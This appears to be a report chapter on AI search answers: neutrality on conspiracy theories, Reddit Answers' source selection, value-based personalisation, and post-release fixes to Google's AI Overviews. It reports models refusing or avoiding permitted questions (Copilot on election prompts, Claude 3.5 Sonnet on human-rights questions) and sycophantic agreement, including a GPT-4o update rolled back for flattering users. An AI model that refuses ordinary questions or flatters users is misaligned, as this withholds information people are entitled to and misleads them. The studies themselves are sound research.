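An even-handed overview can mislead when the evidence settles a question. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, tested this on chemtrails and "15-minute cities". Urban planners use the second term for neighbourhoods where residents can reach most of what they need within a short walk or ride, but conspiracy theorists see such neighbourhoods as a global elite's plan to monitor and control people.

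For a week in January 2026, the researchers collected the first page of Google's results. Some of their queries were general, such as "15-minute cities", and others used words a believer might choose, such as "15 minute city segregation". They drew examples from online forums and Google Trends.

The wording of the queries notably affected the overviews, especially for lesser-known claims. Overviews for believers' queries generally rejected the conspiracy theories, but 12.5 per cent of those about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One of these, for a query about "control", gave critics' concerns as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

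The results for chemtrails were better, perhaps because Google has had longer to work on them. Researchers criticised Google in 2015 for making the theory too visible, and Google then moved the problematic results down. A newer theory may also have fewer pages that refute it, which would leave a model that summarises whatever it retrieves with fewer rebuttals to include.

Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This is close to what Coghlan and colleagues call the Customer Servant role. Matching words this way largely explains the problem, because when someone who already suspects segregation includes that word in a query, the overview draws on pages that use it. This encourages selective exposure even when the summary is faithful to its sources.

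The study covers two theories over one week, so the 12.5 per cent figure is weak evidence about conspiracy theories in general. It also rests on difficult judgments, because a resident can reasonably worry about cameras and sensors in a "smart" city without believing in a plot. *Searching for the Truth*, a conference paper by Kasianenko, Gardam and colleagues (2025), explains a similar difficulty with chemtrails. Some weather modification, such as cloud seeding, is real, and believers cite it as proof of the conspiracy, so an accurate answer has to confirm that cloud seeding exists while rejecting the conspiracy theory.

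### What Reddit Answers keeps from a discussion

With most AI search services, outsiders can't tell which available views were left out. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, avoided this problem by auditing Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search feature. Reddit hosts thousands of discussion communities whose members vote comments up or down. Reddit Answers bases its answers on those discussions, so the researchers could compare the comments it used with the ones it didn't.

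The researchers chose 10 large and 10 small communities where people seek advice on subjects such as money, health, law and parenting. They took 500 posts from each and had a language model turn every post into a short query. They submitted the resulting 10,000 queries three times within hours, which gave 30,000 answers. They also downloaded every discussion that the answers listed as a source, a total of 337,690 threads with 14.68 million comments.

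A typical answer drew on posts from about seven communities. Only 16 to 18 per cent of those posts came from the community where the question originated, and for questions from small communities, about two thirds came from larger ones. The service retrieved the post behind the query in 36 per cent of cases for large communities and 43 per cent for small ones. Popular posts were easier to find. For each increase of about 2.7 times in the post's score, the odds of retrieval rose by 24 per cent for large communities and 16 per cent for small ones.

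The researchers then compared comments within the same thread. They report odds ratios, which measure how the odds of selection change with a feature. For features that vary by degree, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation. The last column of the table shows the resulting chance of selection for a comment that would otherwise have a 10 per cent chance.

| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | Chance of selection instead of 10% |
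| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher position in the thread by votes | 2.88 | 24% |
| Contains an outside link | 2.25 | 20% |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 | 18% |
| More formal language | 1.49 | 14% |
| More directive language, such as "should" or "must" | 1.07 | 11% |
| Warmer, more sociable language | 0.92 | 9% |
| More first-person experience | 0.79 | 8% |
| Marked by Reddit as controversial | 0.74 | 8% |

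Votes mattered most in whether a comment was selected. The median selected comment scored higher than 91 per cent of its thread, compared with 45 per cent for the median unselected comment. Selected comments were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the others. Early comments collect more votes partly because more people see them, so by selecting them the service adds to an advantage that may have little to do with quality.

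The preference for formal language was much stronger than the preference for directive language, which barely changes a comment's chances. Reddit's voters share some of these preferences, so voting explains part of the pattern and the service adds the rest. When the researchers compared comments with similar votes, position and age, the odds ratio for formal language fell from 1.49 to 1.21, and the ratio for personal experience rose from 0.79 to 0.86.

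Unpopular comments, those with a score of zero or below, made up about 5.1 per cent of all comments but only 0.53 per cent of the selected ones. If neutrality means representing views in proportion to their support, such comments deserve little space. Leaving them out does narrow the range of views, though the value of what is lost varies. A community might vote down a parent who calls bed-sharing perfectly safe, but also a midwife who brings unwelcome news.

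The writing stage then removed most of the remaining personal voice. In a comparison on 1,000 queries, words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 per cent of the words in the comments that Reddit Answers quoted and 0.06 per cent of the words in its answers. On the same queries, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 with web search used such words more often than Reddit Answers did, at 0.3 and 0.9 per cent, but still far less than people did.

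If a mother writes, "I dozed off on the sofa and woke up with my son wedged against the cushion," an AI search answer might turn this into "Avoid falling asleep on the sofa with your baby." The advice is sound, but the reader can no longer tell that it comes from one person's frightening experience. Goyal and colleagues call this "evidentiary flattening", because the answer presents one person's story in the same way as a point on which dozens of people agree.

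The pronoun count probably overstates the damage. A language model has never fallen asleep on a sofa and shouldn't write as if it had, but it could keep the testimony without using "I" by writing "one mother describes waking to find her son wedged against the cushion".

The audit shows associations rather than causes, and highly rated comments may answer the question better. The main findings on votes, formality and personal experience remained after additional checks for this possibility, but several smaller ones didn't. The queries also asked for advice rather than political opinions.

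Almost all the variation between repeated runs of the same query came from retrieval. Two runs used exactly the same sources in 42 per cent of cases for large communities and 25 per cent for small ones. For large communities, the answers were nearly identical 90 per cent of the time when the sources were the same, but only once in 8,657 pairs when the sources differed.

### Withholding the answer

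The simplest way to avoid taking a side is to write nothing, and Google seems to do this more often for recent events. In Grossman and colleagues' data, overviews appeared for 4.8 per cent of queries that had started trending within the past five days and for 12.7 per cent of older ones. Caution makes sense because overviews of recent events can be wrong. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, one of these overviews declared Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account supported the claim.

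Companies don't apply the policy consistently. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, examined more than 17,000 Google results from April to June 2025. It found overviews on political and news searches, where Google had suggested it would limit them. In the election study, Copilot refused a fifth of the prompts about the European election and none about the American one. Its refusal rate was 50 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in the other four countries, but each country had so few questions that a single refusal changes the rate a great deal. The study's figures for ChatGPT's website are unreliable, because one table gives a refusal rate of 10 per cent overall and another gives 50 per cent in four of the five countries.

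Fisher and colleagues regard refusing to answer as safe, clear and fair to all sides, but unhelpful. It could also do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. A service that refused questions about one party more often than another would be biased even if every answer it gave was impartial.

Users lose less when a search engine withholds its AI overview than when a chatbot refuses to answer, because they still get a page of links. But the ranked links aren't neutral either. Damião and colleagues found the strongest skew in ordinary search results, and the Australian researchers found YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting conspiracy theories among the links returned for believers' queries.

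### Showing the disagreement

An answer can instead set out both sides, and a large study has tested this approach. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that people on opposing sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They start with the answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, a set economists call the Pareto frontier. They then pick the answer in that set with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

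The researchers collected 200 prompts from Reddit on 20 divisive American issues, including deportation and birthright citizenship, and had five AI models answer them. GPT-5.4 also wrote three special versions of its answers, one from each side's perspective and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows the average approval of GPT-5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

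| GPT-5.4's answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced version was the most neutral by this definition on 60 per cent of the issues and the second most neutral on another 15 per cent. People preferred to read their own side's case, but only by about 0.06 points. A model trained on votes could learn which side each user was on and gain approval by agreeing with them, but the gain over a balanced answer would usually be small.

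The drop in approval wasn't always small. When answers included the other side, conservatives' approval fell by 26 per cent on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14 per cent on moving police funding to social services. Participants rarely disliked balanced answers, but they complained of false balance more often than with default answers. One wrote about school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

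The test has limits when applied to search answers. All the participants were American, nobody compared two answers directly, and approval doesn't show that the arguments were accurate or the best available. The format also allows for only two sides, so it would suit a question about deportation better than one about reforming immigration law, where people want many different things.

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values, so they would include "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not "is climate change occurring?" Under their definition, the neutral answer about chemtrails would be the one that believers and atmospheric scientists approved of equally, which could easily be a vague one. They suggest that having to satisfy opponents would keep answers factual, but they haven't tested this.

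### Retrieving more than one side

A model can't fairly present a view that retrieval never found. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that common retrieval methods look for the most relevant pages and set no limit on how many of them take the same side. If 80 per cent of the relevant pages on immigration favour stricter rules and a service picks five at random, the chance that all five favour stricter rules is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Over thousands of users, the sources would closely match the web's proportions, but about a third of users would get only one side, and a grounding check wouldn't catch this.

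This also makes manipulation possible. A campaign group could publish many accurate but one-sided pages in the hope that they fill the top search results.

One remedy is to search separately for each viewpoint. In *DIVERGE* (2026), a language model reads an answer written from one perspective and generates a question which that answer would address, and the system uses the question as a new search query. On immigration, one perspective might lead to a search for how border enforcement affects illegal crossings, and another to a search for how new workers affect public finances. The model then revises each answer while keeping its perspective, with instructions to correct inaccurate statements and add no new factual claims.

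Goyal and colleagues propose training a retrieval model for Reddit to cover different perspectives and communities, and to find informative comments with few upvotes. They haven't built it, but their repeated queries are a good argument for improving retrieval first, because a better writing model would have received the same narrow set of comments.

Searching by viewpoint works badly when one of the viewpoints is false. For a question about chemtrails, the system would search for believers' pages that an ordinary search might have ranked low. The service therefore has to decide whether a question is open before deciding how widely to search.

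### When the evidence settles the question

When the evidence is clear, an AI search service should give a clear answer. A user who asks whether aircraft are spraying chemicals to control the weather wants to know if it is true, and a service that replies "opinions differ" withholds information it could have given. Such an answer can also harm people other than the user, such as a baby whose parent reads that the danger of infants sleeping on sofas is a matter of debate.

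A firm answer should still give reasons. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam found that overviews often did little more than label a conspiracy theory "misinformation", and they argue that factual and logical explanations are needed to stop such claims from spreading. An answer could explain that the trails behind aircraft form when water vapour from the engines freezes in cold air, which is why they appear on some days and not on others. A reader who distrusts Google can check an explanation like this instead of having to take Google's word.

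Models can be too reluctant to take a position. Fisher and colleagues asked several models questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints in 69 per cent of cases and avoided the question in 17 per cent. GPT-4o answered directly in 65 per cent. However, the researchers chose the desired responses themselves, and people who broadly agree on a right can still disagree about how to apply it. For example, the declaration includes a right to seek asylum, which is central to many arguments over immigration law.

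The main objection to firm answers is that somebody has to decide what counts as settled, and may get it wrong. The overview that named Jake Paul the winner was firm and wrong. This risk is a reason to require strong evidence for firm answers and to state that evidence. But presenting every claim as disputed would also be a mistake, because it would help whoever is spreading a false claim.

Many contested questions contain settled parts, so a service can handle different parts of an answer differently. The number of visas a country issued last year is a fact, but people's views on how many it should issue depend on their values. An answer about 15-minute cities can reject the claim of a secret plan and still report that residents object to restrictions on traffic. The answer to the parent's question should state as fact that falling asleep with a baby on a sofa is dangerous. The American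 and British authorities differ on whether to tell every parent never to share a bed, and the answer can give both positions, with the reasons for each, in two or three sentences.

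## Fitting answers to an individual's values

An answer that gives both the American and the British advice on bed-sharing leaves the choice to the parent. A service could instead fit the answer to the parent, for example by saying more about night feeds if the parent is breastfeeding. It could follow values the parent has stated, infer them from the parent's history, or echo the wording of the question.

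### Three answers to one query

Suppose a parent searches for "benefits of sharing a bed with my baby". The parent has written in the service's settings, "I'm breastfeeding and want to continue. Tell me about risks plainly." The parent's history includes several late-night searches about SIDS and breathing monitors.

| What the service uses | What it assumes | Main content of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
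| Stated values | The parent wants to breastfeed and prefers frank advice | A cot is safest; how to feed safely at night; when never to share a bed |
| History | The parent is afraid of infant death | The risk of SIDS, with figures; advice to use a cot; nothing about feeding |
| Wording | The parent wants reasons in favour | Easier feeds, comfort and a close bond; little or nothing about risk |

All three answers could be free of factual errors. The stated values are the best evidence of what the parent values because the parent gave them on purpose, although a setting from last month may be out of date. The search history is easy to misread, since the parent may have been searching on behalf of a frightened sister. The query's wording is the weakest evidence, because people ask about benefits out of hope, habit or curiosity. Yet a service may follow the wording by default, because retrieval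 looks for pages that match the query.

Adaptation becomes sycophancy when it misleads the parent about the facts. Wanting to breastfeed is a good reason to change an answer's order, tone or practical tips, but it doesn't change the risk to a baby born six weeks early. A developer could test for this by asking the same question under profiles with opposite values and checking that the factual claims and essential warnings stay the same. The profile also shouldn't treat beliefs as values. "I think bed-sharing is harmless" is a factual claim, and an answer that went along with it would be sycophantic.

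Two experiments outside search suggest that such agreement can make people less likely to find the right answer or correct a wrong belief. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule. Of those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, 5.9 per cent found it, compared with 29.5 per cent in a condition based on random sequences. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a chatbot's help, and more of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct when the chatbot was less sycophantic.

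### Ranking posts by values that users choose

One detailed test of using people's stated values to choose content comes from social media. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's own Twitter/X feeds using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, achievement, tradition and personal security. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with similar values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite.

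GPT-4o scored every post on each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each value also had a weight *w* between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The system multiplied each of the post's scores *v* by the matching weight and added up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉.

Suppose a user sets tradition to 1, personal security to 0.25 and everything else to 0. A post about a family in which babies have always slept beside their mothers might score 5 for tradition, giving a total of 5. A post about cot safety might score 6 for personal security, giving a total of 1.5, so it would appear lower. If the user raised personal security to 1, the cot post's total would rise to 6 and it would appear first.

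The researchers checked the labels using 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. GPT-4o's scores differed from the people's average by 0.95 points, while one person's scores differed from the others' average by 1.07. The model was therefore at least as reliable as one human annotator, though an error of nearly a point is considerable on this scale.

In the first experiment, 141 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Each then saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in the platform's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and had to say which was which. They did this four times, with a different value each time, and were right in 76 per cent of the rounds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. About 37 per cent got all four right, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. Participants recognised the feed ranked by caring 90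 per cent of the time, but the one ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people, only 47 per cent of the time.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could adjust between one and five values, or all 19. In 63 per cent of rounds, they correctly picked out the feed that followed their settings. Those who had moved one slider were right in 73 per cent of rounds, and those who had moved more than one in 62 per cent. Once people had moved more than one slider, adding more values made no significant difference.

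People could therefore usually see that their choices had an effect. The experiments didn't test whether they liked the new feeds better or would keep using them. The settings also matched people's personal values only loosely. Among the 47 participants who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation with the questionnaire was 0.39. In a separate interview, one person who cared about nature said they turned that slider down because they expected Twitter users to amplify the worst posts on the subject. People's deliberate choices about what to read can differ from what they say is important to them in life.

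### What would have to change for AI search

This system ranks posts that people have already written. It doesn't write answers, and several parts of it would need changing before it could.

A feed can rank by values alone because it has no question to answer. An AI search service would first have to find relevant, accurate material, and only then use the parent's values to choose among sub-queries, sources and points to include. Relying on the weighted sum alone would also be dangerous, because tradition, if weighted highly, could outweigh a warning about premature babies. A developer could include the values in the part of the reward that measures helpfulness and keep accuracy and essential warnings as hard constraints, as RedNote does with invented claims.

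The labels would also need to measure whether an answer helps the user act on a value. GPT-4o labeled posts by the values they express, and a blog post that calls bed-sharing harmless may express a lot of caring. But a parent who gives caring a high weight wants an answer that helps them look after the baby, which could be a dry list from the NHS.

Finally, users would need a way to see how the settings affected an answer. Participants in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study could compare two feeds of twenty posts each, but someone who reads one short answer can't tell what a different setting would have added. The service could name the values it used and offer the unadapted answer alongside.

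### Leading questions in conversational search

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early experiment on AI search and selective exposure, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether the chat format itself changes what people ask. They gave each of 115 Americans a controversial topic: universal health care, student debt relief, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants stated their opinion, made at least three searches and wrote a short essay.

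The researchers randomly assigned participants to a conventional search engine, a GPT-4 chatbot that answered from retrieved documents, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents per topic, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. Researchers who didn't know which system a participant had used classified every query. The main measure was the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing opinion minus the percentage that went against it.

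In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for one side, and it retrieved only documents that were neutral or supported that side. They recruited 148 new participants for the versions that agreed or disagreed with the user, and used the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group.

| System | Queries for the user's own view minus queries against it |
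| --- | --- |
| Conventional search | 1.5% |
| Neutral chatbot, no links | 15.0% |
| Neutral chatbot with links | 16.2% |
| Chatbot that agreed with the user | 42.9% |
| Chatbot that disagreed with the user | 12.3% |

People made only three or four queries each, so the gap between conventional search and the neutral chatbots was about half a query per person, and the gap between conventional search and the agreeing chatbot was about one and a half. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people write longer and more opinionated messages in a chat, as they would to another person. Some may also have simply accepted what the chatbot offered. One participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for arguments in favour of sanctuary cities.

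The effect on opinions was less clear. In the first experiment, neither participants' stated opinions nor their essays differed significantly between systems, but when participants later read one article on each side, chatbot users showed a wider gap in how much they agreed with each. Opinions moved 0.27 points further in their original direction on a six-point scale with the agreeing chatbot and did not move with the neutral one. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. The disagreeing chatbot led to more balanced essays but hardly changed what people asked.

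Participants didn't rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one, so a service that relies on complaints to detect sycophancy may miss it. Users of the neutral chatbots also spent longer on responses that supported their views (117 seconds, versus 79 for opposing ones) and gave those responses slightly more thumbs-ups. Rewarding a neutral system for either time spent or thumbs-ups could therefore teach it to agree with users.

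Conventional search users also showed bias, partly in which articles they opened. They opened an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other, but the measure in the table doesn't count these clicks.

### Whether slanted answers change beliefs

Later studies confirm that the wording of a question can affect beliefs, but they disagree about whether AI makes this worse. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with nearly 10,000 participants, which found a modest but consistent link between people's beliefs and the slant of their search terms. In a study of searches about the health effects of food and drink, only 8 per cent of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm what they already believed, so slanted wording is poor evidence that a person wants a slanted answer.

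Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random to isolate the effect of wording. In one study, people read ChatGPT's answer to either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and their beliefs afterwards differed by half a standard deviation. The gap was about as large for predictions of gas prices and crime, even though ChatGPT's answers also mentioned the opposing view. When other participants searched Google with the same terms, the gap was much larger for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices and smaller for crime, so neither technology consistently had the larger effect. In another study, 52 per cent of students told to search for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink, compared with 36 per cent of those told to search for its risks.

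An AI search service seems able to satisfy users without repeating the slant of their questions. In one of the studies, 793 people asked a chatbot how ageing affects mental ability. Half received an answer optimised for relevance and half a balanced one of the same maximum length. People who received the balanced answer came away with a more positive view of ageing, and they rated their answer just as useful and relevant as the other group rated theirs. This doesn't show that the balanced answers were more accurate. Query decomposition is a natural place to correct the slant. Leung and Urminsky saw an AI version of Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into a search for its pros and cons, though not consistently.

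*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counter-evidence. In the study, 1,147 people in the UK researched political topics such as immigration and climate change using either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, to almost exactly the same extent. In separate tests with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed, which made no detectable difference. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, likewise found that Americans learned about as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google.

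These results don't contradict Sharma and colleagues' main finding, because the studies measured what people believed or learned rather than how they worded their queries. People may ask a chatbot more one-sided questions and still learn the facts, particularly when a researcher has told them to find out about a topic. But the larger study casts doubt on the idea that a single session with an agreeable chatbot changes people's beliefs much. On polarisation, *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with language models left participants' views slightly more spread out but didn't significantly change the gap between Democrats and Republicans. None of this evidence covers a service that has adapted to someone over years.

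### An audit of baby care and pregnancy questions

Wording might matter more when a parent acts on the answer the same night. In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy for *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025). An AI Overview appeared for 84 per cent of them and a featured snippet for about a third. Both appeared for 322 questions, and the two were inconsistent in about a third of those cases.

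Most inconsistencies concerned numbers, such as how long baby acne lasts, or conditions that only one of the two mentioned. The two directly contradicted each other in only about 2 per cent of the 322 pairs. In one, the overview called feta unsafe during pregnancy while the snippet listed it among safe foods. The danger comes from feta made with unpasteurised milk, so each was right about some feta, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't have known that.

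Only 11 per cent of the overviews and 7 per cent of the snippets advised the reader to consult a health professional. These figures are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need such advice, and many of the questions they used were harmless. They also counted no other safeguard. An overview that warned about alcohol, smoking and sofas but didn't mention a doctor would have counted as having no safeguard, while one that omitted all three warnings but ended with "talk to your doctor" would have counted as having one.

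To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote 157 questions in three versions each, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" For 118 of the questions, all three versions produced an overview. Coders judged whether each overview mainly discussed benefits, mainly discussed harms, or was neutral. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the question and the slant of the answer (p = 0.08). Earlier audits had reported such a link but had not held the topic and type of question constant.

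This is reassuring for parents, but it doesn't prove that wording has no effect. The p-value is fairly close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and the test treated the three versions of a question as unrelated, which makes a small effect harder to detect. Wording also influenced how often an overview appeared, from 76 per cent of the time for the "safe" versions to 87 per cent for the "unsafe" ones. If Google withheld an overview for one version of a question, the comparison excluded all three, so some of the most sensitive questions may be missing.

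The words "safe" and "unsafe" are also mild cues on a subject with much medical consensus. Wording mattered more in the tests of conspiracy theories, where searching with a believer's vocabulary leads to pages by believers. The researchers weren't logged in to a Google account, so the audit can't show how answers adapt to a person's history.

### Whether a service should adapt to the person

One reason to adapt answers to users' values is respect for people's own ends. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that giving users control respects their autonomy and protects their freedom to choose what they listen to. People who set a central standard can't anticipate everyone's needs, and a service that refuses to adapt isn't neutral. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in existing Twitter feeds. The order of posts in those feeds was almost unrelated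 to the order that users' own settings produced. An AI search service that ignores a parent's values similarly relies on other people's values, such as those of its raters or of one country's paediatricians. A family in Leeds whose babies have always slept beside their mothers may get more from an answer that explains how to reduce the danger than from one that only tells them to stop.

Critics worry that people will shut themselves off from other values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues call this a "value bubble". They reply that evidence for similar bubbles on social media is weak, and that engagement-based feeds may already have narrowed the range of values for everybody. They also suggest limiting how far a user can suppress any value, or looking for content that expresses an opposing value but still has broad appeal. The point about weak evidence is less convincing for AI search, because someone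 scrolling through a feed will probably come across other views by accident, while a short answer may contain only one. The limits on suppression would transfer well, since a service could let users choose which view to read first without letting them remove all the others.

Profiling is a greater concern when a service infers users' values than when users state them. To guess what a parent cares about, a service has to keep and analyse searches that may reveal an illness, a religion or a troubled marriage. The parent may never learn what the service concluded, and so can't correct a mistake. The simulated users in NExT-Search would have the same problem. A service could reduce the risk by asking instead of guessing, and by using the reply for only one conversation. Stated values can be sensitive too, but users can decide which ones to reveal. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also mention re-ranking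 content privately on the user's device, though they propose it as a defence against platforms or governments that impose their values.

The firmest limit is harm to others, because respecting a parent's goals doesn't give the parent a right to endanger the baby. The same applies when a parent who values natural living asks about vaccines, since other children can catch the disease. Google already seems to withhold some answers of this kind. Hu and colleagues found 157 overviews in the code of results pages that users couldn't see, and these often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion content. Withholding answers is a crude way to prevent harm, and it depends on the company's view of which opinions are unacceptable. A milder option for bed-sharing is to explain to the family in Leeds how to follow their custom more safely, and to include the warnings about alcohol, smoking, sofas and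 premature birth whatever the parent's settings are.

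## How faulty answers are corrected after release

An answer will sometimes omit even an essential warning, and the company then has to fix the answer after people have started reading it. Suppose an AI Overview tells parents that sharing a bed with a baby is safe as long as nobody in the bed smokes. Google could change that one answer quickly. Changing the system that produced it would take longer, but might also correct answers that nobody has complained about.

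### Five repairs, from narrow to broad

The narrowest repair is to block the overview for one query, so that "can my baby sleep in our bed?" brings up only links. A company can also block overviews for a class of queries, such as all those that software identifies as being about infant sleep. It can keep the overview but change which sources the system may use, for example by excluding parenting blogs. It can add a rule to the instructions that the model receives with every query, such as that answers about infant sleep must mention alcohol, sofas and premature birth. Retraining changes the model itself, through new examples or a different reward, and may affect everything it writes.

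| Repair | Likely speed | What it misses | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block one query | Hours | Other wordings of the same question | Search with paraphrases |
| Restrict a class of queries | Days | Questions the software doesn't recognise | Count how often overviews appear across the class |
| Change eligible sources | Days | Errors the model makes from good sources | Compare the cited sites before and after |
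| Edit instructions | Hours or days | Cases where the model ignores the instruction | Rerun a fixed set of questions, including unrelated ones |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Faults that the reward doesn't measure | Test on questions kept out of training |

The correction speeds are rough estimates, since companies seldom publish them. Restoring the previous model, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, is much faster than retraining but helps only when the previous model doesn't have the same fault.

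A broad fix can do more damage than a narrow one. Excluding blogs and forums would remove a post that calls bed-sharing harmless, but it would also remove useful first-hand accounts from parents. Restricting every question about infant sleep would remove good answers along with bad ones.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a faulty answer has been fixed, because the same query can produce different answers. If the faulty answer appears in one search out of 20, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten searches in a row will miss it even when nothing has been fixed. It takes 59 searches to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

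*Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (Mitra, 2026) describes an Islamophobic overview that Mitra, who researches search engines, saw in an Instagram post and was able to reproduce. Replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" didn't seem to produce the same kind of answer, but other people had reported similar ones about other religions. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly vary with the user, the place and the time, and that Google may also be choosing among possible answers partly at random. A single harmless answer a week later would therefore be weak evidence that Google had fixed the problem.

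### The rocks and glue of May 2024

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and people were soon sharing absurd answers on social media. Google traced these answers to several causes. Hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks a person should eat, a gap known as a "data void". A geological software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject, so the overview linked to that company's site. The advice to stick cheese to pizza with glue came from a discussion forum. In a few other cases, the model misread a page.

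Before the launch, Google deliberately tried to provoke bad answers, tested samples of typical queries and ran the feature on part of its live traffic. But almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries was unlikely to include the question. A grounding check wouldn't have caught the error either, because the answer matched its source.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes and that it doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one. Its examples cover the three narrowest repairs in the table. It restricted overviews for some classes of queries by detecting nonsensical questions better and showing fewer overviews where they had proved less helpful, including on some health topics. It limited the use of satire and of user-generated content that could give misleading advice. It also took action on individual overviews that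 broke its content policies.

Google found a policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI overview. This rate measures policy breaches rather than errors, and a dangerous answer to one popular query would count once however many people read it.

These repairs were designed to be broad, but later cases show gaps in them. The overview that wrongly named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match, in Grossman and colleagues' data from December 2025, relied on a Facebook post that was both satirical and user-generated. Google also said in 2024 that it aimed not to show overviews on "hard news topics". Yet *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that searches about a death in the news that week brought up summaries with details of the suicide at the top of the page. British newspapers have a code that tells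 them to avoid excessive detail of this kind.

A few failures don't show how often the limits fail. Measuring that would require counting the overviews based on satire or forum jokes before and after the changes, and no outside group appears to have done so.

### The liver tests of January 2026

In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews about liver blood tests gave normal ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) explains that readers could wrongly conclude that their own results were healthy. The ranges may have been right for some people, so a grounding check would probably miss the omission.

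Google then withdrew the overviews for two queries about normal ranges, one for liver blood tests and the other for liver function tests. Two days after the *Guardian*'s report, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced an overview. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google had removed overviews for specific flagged phrases, not for health searches as a whole. According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, the *Guardian* found that slightly rewording the same queries could still trigger overviews.

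Blocking single queries would produce this result. Google told the *Guardian* that it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements. It may also have been working on a broader repair, which would take longer than a block. The overviews that remained for reworded queries weren't necessarily bad. One that explained how the normal range depends on age and sex would help a patient more than no overview.

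Google kept showing overviews on health searches afterwards. Xu and colleagues found them in an audit that spring, and Agnoli and colleagues found them in another in September. Neither team repeated the January queries, so the audits don't show whether health answers had improved.

### Who reports a fault when users don't

People who believe a false answer have no reason to press thumbs-down or fill in a feedback form. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to its defamation complaint against Google, reported by the marketing news site PPC Land, former customers said they had learned through Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued the company. Those customers would probably have rated the answer as useful, because they thought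 it had saved them from a dishonest firm. The company, which would have recognized the claim as false, found out about it only after losing business.

A person harmed by a missing warning can't recognise the fault, so someone usually has to search systematically to find it. Journalists did this for the liver tests, and charities can add pressure. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* presents an open letter signed by 115 British health organisations.

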